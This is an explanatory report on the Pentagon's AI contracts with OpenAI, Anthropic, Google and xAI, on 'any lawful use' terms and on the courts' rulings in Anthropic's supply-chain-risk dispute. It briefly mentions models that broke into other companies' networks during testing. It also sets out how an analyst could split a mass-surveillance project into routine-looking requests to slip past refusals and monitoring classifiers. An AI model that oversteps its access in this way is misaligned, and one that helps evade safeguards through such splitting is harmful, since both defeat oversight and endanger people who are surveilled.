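Israel's terms for Google and Amazon became public through a leak. Some of the Pentagon's terms with the AI labs came out in September 2026, when The Intercept's lawsuit produced documents on the 2025 prototype agreements and their later amendments. The documents are fairly clear about what the companies promised to do for the military but much less clear about what the military may not do with the models, partly because the government blacked out the one section whose title suggests it covers those limits.

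### The released contracts

All four agreements call for prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in the wording quoted by The Intercept. They also share an "information sharing" provision, under which the Pentagon gives the labs test data and briefings, and the labs in return tell the Pentagon how their models perform and where they think the technology is going. Google has the extra duties of reporting on how adversaries of the United States use AI, in both classified and unclassified sessions, and leading seminars on deploying AI responsibly.

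The Pentagon hoped that this exchange would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Citing the last item, Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed these contracts long before they spoke of firm red lines on autonomous weapons, and she doubted that the red lines meant much. Her criticism is partly fair, but "autonomous systems" can also mean supply trucks and unarmed drones, which a lab could work on without letting its model fire weapons.

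Khlaaf saw a conflict of interest in the risk forecasts that the contracts require, and she also doubted their quality. In her view, the labs have so far offered little evidence and have favored dangers that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She cited recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Those incidents are a reason to doubt the labs' control over their products, although the labs did disclose what happened.

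Later versions of the contracts added new deliverables, but the government withheld the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The most informative amendment is OpenAI's, dated February 27, 2026, which covers classified networks. It has OpenAI place engineers with the military to help government employees install and use its system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands. The government redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section in full.

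None of the released papers for Google or xAI has an oversight section, but a similar section may exist in papers that the government has not released, since The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network contracts. It is also unclear from the title of OpenAI's section whether OpenAI would check how the military uses the model or the military would check OpenAI's work.

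### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most contested document in the release is an updated version of OpenAI's prototype agreement, numbered P00003. One deliverable is testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Biddle noted that the paperwork doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon wanted the models to stop refusing.

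OpenAI and the Pentagon both call the document a draft. According to OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, the Pentagon proposed the language, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon agreed to take it out.

There are reasons to question this. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document signed by both sides on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document with the disputed phrase was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon aide offered a full explanation of the mix-up and then stopped answering.

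OpenAI is probably right about the executed text, because releasing the correct document could disprove its flat denial. But by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon did ask for the wording. The February 27 contract also has a section under the same heading as before, "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government redacted all of its text.

Khlaaf thought "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". It may have, but agencies can also have ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes a 2025 case in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A public health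 agency has legitimate questions about dangerous germs that a public chatbot might reasonably refuse to answer. But "minimal" doesn't specify any requests that a model must still refuse, and a contract could list them instead.

### The "any lawful use" clause

The Pentagon set out its general policy on the limits suppliers place on their models in a public AI strategy memo, which Hegseth issued on January 9 (Department of War, 2026). He gave the department 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services. He also required the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", ruled out models with ideological "tuning", and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity".

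In fall 2025, when Anthropic was discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to remove all usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The January memo then made this demand a rule for every supplier.

Much of the rest of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting a model to do reliably what people intend). He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Several of the restraints on military AI are the Pentagon's own policies, so this waiver power affects what an "any lawful use" clause permits.

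The main argument for the clause is democratic, since voters elect the president and Congress but not the executives of AI companies. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders in February that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said a few uses went beyond what the technology could do safely or would undermine democratic values. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's plans, also worried about private companies making decisions in warfare that are a state's responsibility.

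Warren argued that a standard allowing every lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. The commentator thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called the clause "highly unusual language". Another problem is that the government, as the customer, usually decides what is lawful. Telephone carriers in the 2000s also received official assurances, based on legal reasoning they could not easily check.

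In June, President Trump extended the policy beyond the Pentagon with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which went to the heads of the CIA and the FBI as well as to Hegseth. The memo requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

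### The companies' own limits

Anthropic put its limits in a usage policy. The partners that supplied Claude to the Pentagon agreed to a special version with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. As of January 2026, this version allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During the talks over GenAI.mil, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two bans.

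Amodei explained his concerns about lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance in emails to Michael, the under secretary. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. In surveillance, he wrote, Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and AI made possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

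The argument about weapons is mostly about engineering, so it could stop applying if the model improved. The argument about surveillance would hold even if Claude worked perfectly, because it is partly about how much power a government should have. The Pentagon has a stronger case against the surveillance argument, since an AI company has no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should give up. But a company does not need such expertise to turn down work, and Congress had not settled the question.

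The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its lines. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restrictions beyond its usage policy. Still, Michael's practical worry is understandable, since a commander would not want an operation to depend on a call to the company.

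Of the four labs, only OpenAI has published wording from its classified agreement. Its February 28 post lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system. The contract language in the same post is looser. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", and most of the limits that follow repeat existing law or policy. Biddle concluded that the deal allows any use the government considers legal.

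The original surveillance clause was especially weak because it banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so an official could argue that monitoring with a stated purpose was constrained. On March 2 OpenAI published a much stronger amendment. The amendment bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that such use would need "a follow-on modification" to the contract, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

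Google and xAI have published no comparable terms, and neither answered The Intercept's questions about its contract. The Pentagon announced in May that both would supply models for "lawful operational use". OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer all labs the same terms, but there is no public evidence that it did. Warren gave Hegseth until July 20 to provide the full text of all eight May agreements and to say whether they were identical and how they differed from xAI's February agreement.

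| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | Uses allowed by a special usage policy | "All lawful purposes" | "Lawful operational use" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | Not published |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | May not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Not published |
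| Other limits | Offered to drop most of them | No high-stakes decisions that law or policy reserves for a person; no use by Pentagon intelligence agencies | Not published |
| Delivery | A fixed model on the customer's systems | A cloud service with safeguards that OpenAI runs | Not published |

### What the law allows

If a contract permits every lawful use, the law sets the limits. Many laws cover surveillance, but they leave a large gap. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon is limited mainly by its own policy, which it can change.

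OpenAI's contract names the main legal authorities on surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and often requires a warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court's approval to wiretap people inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence collection that the act does not cover, and a president can change it without Congress.

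Most of these rules concern information that the government intercepts or compels someone to hand over, which leaves a gap when it buys the information. Apps and advertisers collect records of where people's phones have been, and data brokers sell those records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before demanding a long history of a customer's movements from a phone company, but it did not rule on data for sale. Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires "vast commercial datasets" that include Americans' personal data. She asked whether it buys location data in bulk and whether it uses AI to analyze what it buys.

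AI makes this gap more important. An office with ten analysts can use a file of billions of location records to look up only a few people a day. A model that can write its own software and work through the results could help them trace everyone in the file. The government would have bought the same data under the same law, but its analysts' time would no longer limit how much it could learn.

When an agency monitors a foreigner abroad, it also picks up messages from Americans who write to that person. Officials call this incidental collection. Warren asked whether the May agreements allow it. OpenAI's amendment bans only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it probably does not ban incidental collection.

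The June memorandum prohibits using AI for unlawful surveillance, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government. That ban does not restrict purchases that are already legal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

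There are fewer rules on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon generally defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Warren noted that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using one. The main restraint is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. Warren asked how the Pentagon decides which level of judgment is appropriate.

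The directive may soon change. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about September 3, to update it, and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth how he would protect American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. He also raised concerns about the "compressed" schedule, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

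Others want the update to widen the directive. CSIS proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would matter for language models, which are more likely to rank targets than to steer a missile. A model that recommends targets for a person to approve may not count as an autonomous weapon under the current definition, even if the person approves nearly all of them. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for a more modest update to terms that people often confuse.

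A weaker directive could also weaken OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says this is not a concern because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording supports this only in part. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its 2023 date, so that requirement may well survive a rewrite. But an undated sentence bans the model from independently directing weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban may cover less if a new policy requires less control. Other parts of the contract may fix this, but OpenAI has not published them.

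OpenAI also relies on offering the model only through the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is reasonable for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its signal. It is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, because a model in a distant data center could still choose the target.

### How a ban on mass surveillance would work in practice

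Suppose a military command buys phone location records covering two million Americans. It wants the names and home addresses of those who regularly visit the consulates of certain foreign countries. The command is trying to catch spies, so officials can give a foreign intelligence reason for the project. Several safeguards might stop it.

**Contract wording.** If the contract allows any lawful use, the project can go ahead once the Pentagon's lawyers decide it is legal. Anthropic's ban would probably cover it, although the command could argue that it was investigating only the few hundred people it flagged. OpenAI's first clause might have allowed it, since the search had a purpose and the data was for sale. The March amendment is much better here, because it mentions bought data and the tracking is plainly deliberate. But even a clear clause stops only people who know about it and intend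 to comply, so it might well persuade a cautious Pentagon lawyer but wouldn't stop an analyst who had never read the contract.

**Model refusals.** If an analyst described the whole project, the model might refuse, though a government model is less likely to do so than a commercial one. The analyst could also split the work into requests that each look like routine data processing, such as removing duplicate records, matching coordinates to buildings, and finding where each phone is overnight.

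The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a deployed Claude model is static. Any refusals Anthropic has trained into it therefore remain until the Pentagon replaces the model. To add a refusal after learning of an abuse, Anthropic would have to train a new model, and the Pentagon would have to accept it.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before they approve it, using prompts that resemble real work. They would probably notice if it refused to process location data, and could ask Anthropic to change that. A refusal they missed might cause more trouble. In the lawsuit, the government's lawyers said they feared Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect its own moral judgments. A lab that wants its model to refuse surveillance work therefore has good reason to tell the customer beforehand,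 though it may then have to bargain over the refusal.

A program that reviewed many requests together might recognize a project even if an analyst had split it across them. Anthropic can watch for misuse in its commercial product and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a more limited tool gives each prompt a risk score, but the tool cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. The scores would help only if someone in the government, or at a partner with access, looked at them and objected.

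These facts helped Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had justified its action against the company partly by claiming that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic's head of public sector work explained in a declaration why it could not, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. But if Anthropic cannot interfere with Claude, it also cannot block uses that break its rules. The court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

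OpenAI says it can do better because it runs its own safety software in the cloud, including classifiers, which are programs that check requests or answers for forbidden content. It says these will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If the software can see the traffic on a classified network, it is the safeguard most likely to catch the consulate project. OpenAI has not explained who reads the warnings or whether the classifiers can connect requests made on different days. The June memorandum may also restrict OpenAI's ability to update the classifiers. According to Carahsoft's summary, agencies must ensure that no vendor can modify a system in use without federal knowledge and approval.

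OpenAI's on-site engineers would be well placed to notice the project if the command asked them to help build it. Connecting two million phones to names and addresses would take substantial work, and an engineer would probably ask what it was for. They would be much less likely to notice if a few analysts did it on their own, or if the engineers lacked clearance for the project. The company also promises that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", but doesn't specify what they will see or whether they can stop anything. The engineers' everyday job is to help the customer, and one who did object might, like Google's cleared staff in Israel, be barred from telling managers.

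Anthropic's experience suggests that even asking questions can create distrust. One of its executives, talking to a software vendor, reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company.

**Termination.** OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. It would first have to learn of the breach, through one of the safeguards above or from a journalist. It might then have to show that the surveillance was intentional, using evidence that the government could classify.

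The government may be able to keep using a model after the contract ends. Anthropic cannot shut down a copy of Claude that it has already delivered. It could withhold new models and support, but the command could keep using the old one. Removing a model takes time even when the customer wants it gone. Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, but in September, more than six months later, about a tenth of the classified work had still not moved. OpenAI might be able to cut off a cloud service faster. But the June memorandum also tells agencies to make sure no vendor can disable a system in use without their approval, so OpenAI might need the government's permission to cut off access.

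## What can the government do to a supplier that refuses its terms?

Anthropic refused to sign an "any lawful use" clause in February 2026. Within about a week, officials threatened to force the company to supply Claude, told every federal agency to stop using it, barred defense contractors from dealing with the company, and designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. A federal court in California later found most of this unlawful, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the one designation that the California court had no power to review.

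### From talks to an ultimatum

The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier until the talks failed. According to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a Pentagon agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the department identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026. The company's two disputed restrictions were in force throughout.

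The talks over putting Claude on GenAI.mil began in fall 2025. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Michael, the under secretary, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

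By then the argument was public. In January Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. News stories quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Both Michael and Amodei complained in their emails about the "noise".

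Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. On February 26, Amodei replied in a public statement that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

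At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for departments like the Pentagon to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

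Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use the model, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending all use.

The Pentagon produced its formal justification after the announcement. On that same Monday, March 2, Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. (The appeals court dated this order March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic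 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).)

### What each measure requires and how far it reaches

**Choosing another supplier.** The Pentagon may buy AI from any company it likes, and Anthropic never disputed this. The Pentagon can let an agreement lapse, end it under the usual rules, or write a new requirement that Claude does not meet. If officials think a company is unfit for any federal work, they can also suspend or debar it, which normally involves notice and a chance to respond. However, since the 1990s the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution bars the government from ending a contractor's work to punish speech on public matters, unless the government's interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's rights.

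Congress passed 10 U.S.C. 3252 in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. To reduce supply chain risk, the law lets the secretary of defense keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons, including as a subcontractor. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

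The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives the head of any covered agency a similar power, at 41 U.S.C. 4713. The agency can refuse to contract with a supplier and can forbid its other contractors to use that supplier on the agency's work. The agency head must make much the same written findings, but the statute defines supply chain risk more broadly. The definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. The agency must normally notify the supplier and hear its response first, but it can delay this step if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

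To challenge an action taken under section 4713, a supplier must file directly in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and no other court may hear the case. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in Washington against the section 4713 designation and another in California against the other actions it was challenging.

No statute authorized Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, as the government's lawyers conceded. They argued that the court should therefore assume he had not meant it literally. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, rejected this argument, partly because the Pentagon could enforce the order without a statute by quietly giving contracts to other companies. Law firms had already advised clients to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic, and at the first hearing the government refused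 to agree to an injunction against the order.

The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill orders for national defense ahead of their other customers' orders. Hegseth threatened to use it in a more unusual way, to make a company provide its product without the conditions it attaches. It is unclear whether the act allows this, particularly if Anthropic would have had to train a new version of Claude to comply. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the administration had apparently dropped the idea by February 27 in favor of the designation and the ban.

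| Measure | Legal requirement | Reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Ordinary procurement rules | The Pentagon's own purchases | Available throughout |
| Section 3252 | Written findings; explanation to Congress | National security systems, including subcontractors | Unlawful, August 27 |
| Section 4713 | Written findings; notice first unless urgent | An agency's information technology, including its contractors' work for it | Upheld, September 25 |
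| Ban on contractors' dealings | No law allows it | All business between Anthropic and any military contractor | Unlawful, August 27 |
| President's order to agencies | No statute cited | Every federal agency | Unlawful retaliation, August 27 |
| Defense Production Act | Untested for this purpose | Would have compelled supply | Threatened only |

The differences matter most to other companies. Suppose a radar manufacturer uses Claude in a radar's software, in drafting engineering reports for the Pentagon, and in a chatbot for civilian customers. If the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, the manufacturer could keep using it unless its own contract forbade that. Section 3252 would cover the radar if it was part of a national security system, and might cover the reports if Claude did a significant part of the work. Section 4713 would probably cover both. Neither law would cover the chatbot. Hegseth's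 order would have covered all three uses. The March injunction ruling (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*) used a customer service chatbot to illustrate how broad the order was. It also noted that the government had never before labeled a domestic company a supply chain risk.

### The California ruling

Lin blocked the two public orders and the section 3252 designation on March 26 while the case continued. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

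She first found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. The company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Officials themselves had supplied much of the evidence of motive. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" through the press.

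The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had quietly turned down the clause. Lin doubted this, mainly because the same restrictions had applied to Claude for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and because the emails between the negotiators were respectful to the end. She concluded that the government was working toward a deal in one group of messages while senior officials prepared to make a public example of the company.

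The timing supports the government's case more than Lin acknowledged. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term and made it two days before Amodei's public statement. Anthropic could presumably have avoided the orders of February 27 by signing. But its refusal does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor could not use it for unrelated work. A wish to punish a critic explains those measures much better.

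Lin also thought the case did not call for the test that applies when the government acts as an employer or customer, which is more lenient to the government, since a customer does not normally forbid third parties to trade with a company it has stopped using. She wrote that Anthropic would have won under that test as well, because the measures went far beyond any risk the government had identified. When she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, he would not answer yes or no.

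Her second main finding was that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The Fifth Amendment usually entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government damages its reputation and takes away its right to compete for contracts. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. The lack of notice mattered because Michael believed that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and the company could have corrected that belief in a day.

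Lin relied here on a recent D.C. Circuit decision about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court held that the government must share its unclassified evidence and let a company respond before applying such a label, unless there is a particular need for urgency.

Lin also reasoned that Section 3252 is about adversaries who act covertly, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. An IT supplier does not become an enemy of the United States when it "stubbornly insists" on a contract term. The government had also given up its original theory. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in future updates, and by summer the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They conceded that Claude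 was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model, so the government's only remaining argument was that it did not trust the company.

The procedure was also poor. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees that did not describe the milder measures he had considered. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. He explained that reorganizations had moved responsibility for AI assessments to his office, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulations. Even a fair-minded official would have found it hard to judge a company's trustworthiness while arguing with it.

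Anthropic lost one significant claim, that the president had no power to order every agency to drop a product. It argued the point only briefly, and Lin ruled against it. A president might therefore be able to issue a similar order with a better reason and less insulting language. Lin also made clear that the Pentagon could still stop using Claude by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive to Anthropic from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of having a court manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during an active military conflict, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in Clearinghouse's collection of civil rights cases. But they agreed to hear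 the case quickly.

At the May 19 argument, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. She saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

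The judges divided the same way on September 25 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk of the kind section 4713 covers.

It gave three reasons. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude to block tasks the company does not want it to perform. Those restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

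Lin had considered largely the same facts and read them very differently. The refusals she discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using the government model. The dispute over the overseas operation appears to be the one that began with an Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor. Lin saw no reason in either episode to suspect sabotage. The majority did not need to expect sabotage, because on its reading it was enough that there was a risk the supplier's choices would stop the product from working.

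The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly, explained its reasons and given the company a fair chance to contest them. After Anthropic asked for reconsideration, the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3. The company filed a second petition challenging that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court decided both petitions together.

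This part of the ruling depends heavily on urgency, since the statute allows the government to give notice afterward only when national security requires immediate action. That urgency is hard to accept because the Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude and kept negotiating with Anthropic. A long removal period does not prove that a product is safe, because replacing software in the middle of a conflict takes time. But if the Pentagon could keep using Claude until September, it could probably have taken a few days in March to hear from Anthropic first.

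On speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic would not accept an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. This is plausible for the section 4713 designation considered alone, because the Pentagon wanted the same clause from every supplier and a customer can refuse a product whose terms it dislikes. The same finding would be much harder to support for the order to every contractor, which was not before the court.

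### How both rulings can stand at once

The rulings cover different government actions under different laws. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and the two public orders. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 designation, which was outside Lin's jurisdiction. Neither court has authority over the other.

The statutes also differ in wording. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", and Lin doubted that an open disagreement over terms could make Anthropic one. Section 4713 refers to "any person" and uses the verb "manipulate", which is milder than "subvert" and could describe a company that trains its model to refuse certain work. A judge could reasonably find that Anthropic met the definition in section 4713 but not the one in section 3252.

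The broader reading also has problems. In section 4713, "manipulate" appears near "sabotage" and "maliciously", which suggests that Congress was thinking of hostile acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements pointed to other threats. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision increases uncertainty for contractors. CCIA had supported Anthropic in the case, but its worry is reasonable, because every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests and nobody can fully predict what any model will do. If those traits are enough, the Pentagon could exclude almost any lab, and the main requirement would be its own finding that no milder measure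 would work.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Both designations date from March 3, and the Pentagon defended both largely with Michael's memo. Lin concluded that officials had acted to punish speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that they had acted over a contract term. The findings differ partly because Lin was judging the whole campaign and the majority only its narrowest piece. That still leaves open why Michael counted press coverage as a security risk in his memo.

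The surviving restrictions let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Other agencies do not have to follow the president's order, and defense contractors may use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

### The best case for each side

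The government's best argument is that a commander has to know in advance whether a tool will work. If a model refuses a lawful task during an operation, people may die before anyone can replace it. The Pentagon cannot tell from a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) which requests it will refuse, and testing covers only the situations that testers think of. Anthropic told the Pentagon that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created the company. An official could reasonably wonder whether such a company would build those limits into its next model, regardless of the contract's terms.

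The democratic argument for the "any lawful use" clause supports this. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Fifteen others supported Anthropic, from groups as varied as former military leaders and Catholic theologians, though the count is better evidence of who was alarmed than of which side was right on the law.

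The government's case is also stronger because ending Anthropic's own agreement would not have removed Claude, which had reached the military mostly inside other companies' products. Lin answered that the ordinary debarment rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. But the rule she quoted exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude. The Pentagon could instead have banned Claude in its contracts, although it would have had to change many existing ones.

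Anthropic's best argument is that it offered to leave and help the Pentagon install a competitor's product, which a supplier that wanted to control military operations would be unlikely to do. The government eventually accepted that Anthropic could not have interfered with the models already in use, and the Pentagon decides whether to install each new one. The Pentagon also searched Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended changes, and the government did not claim to have found any.

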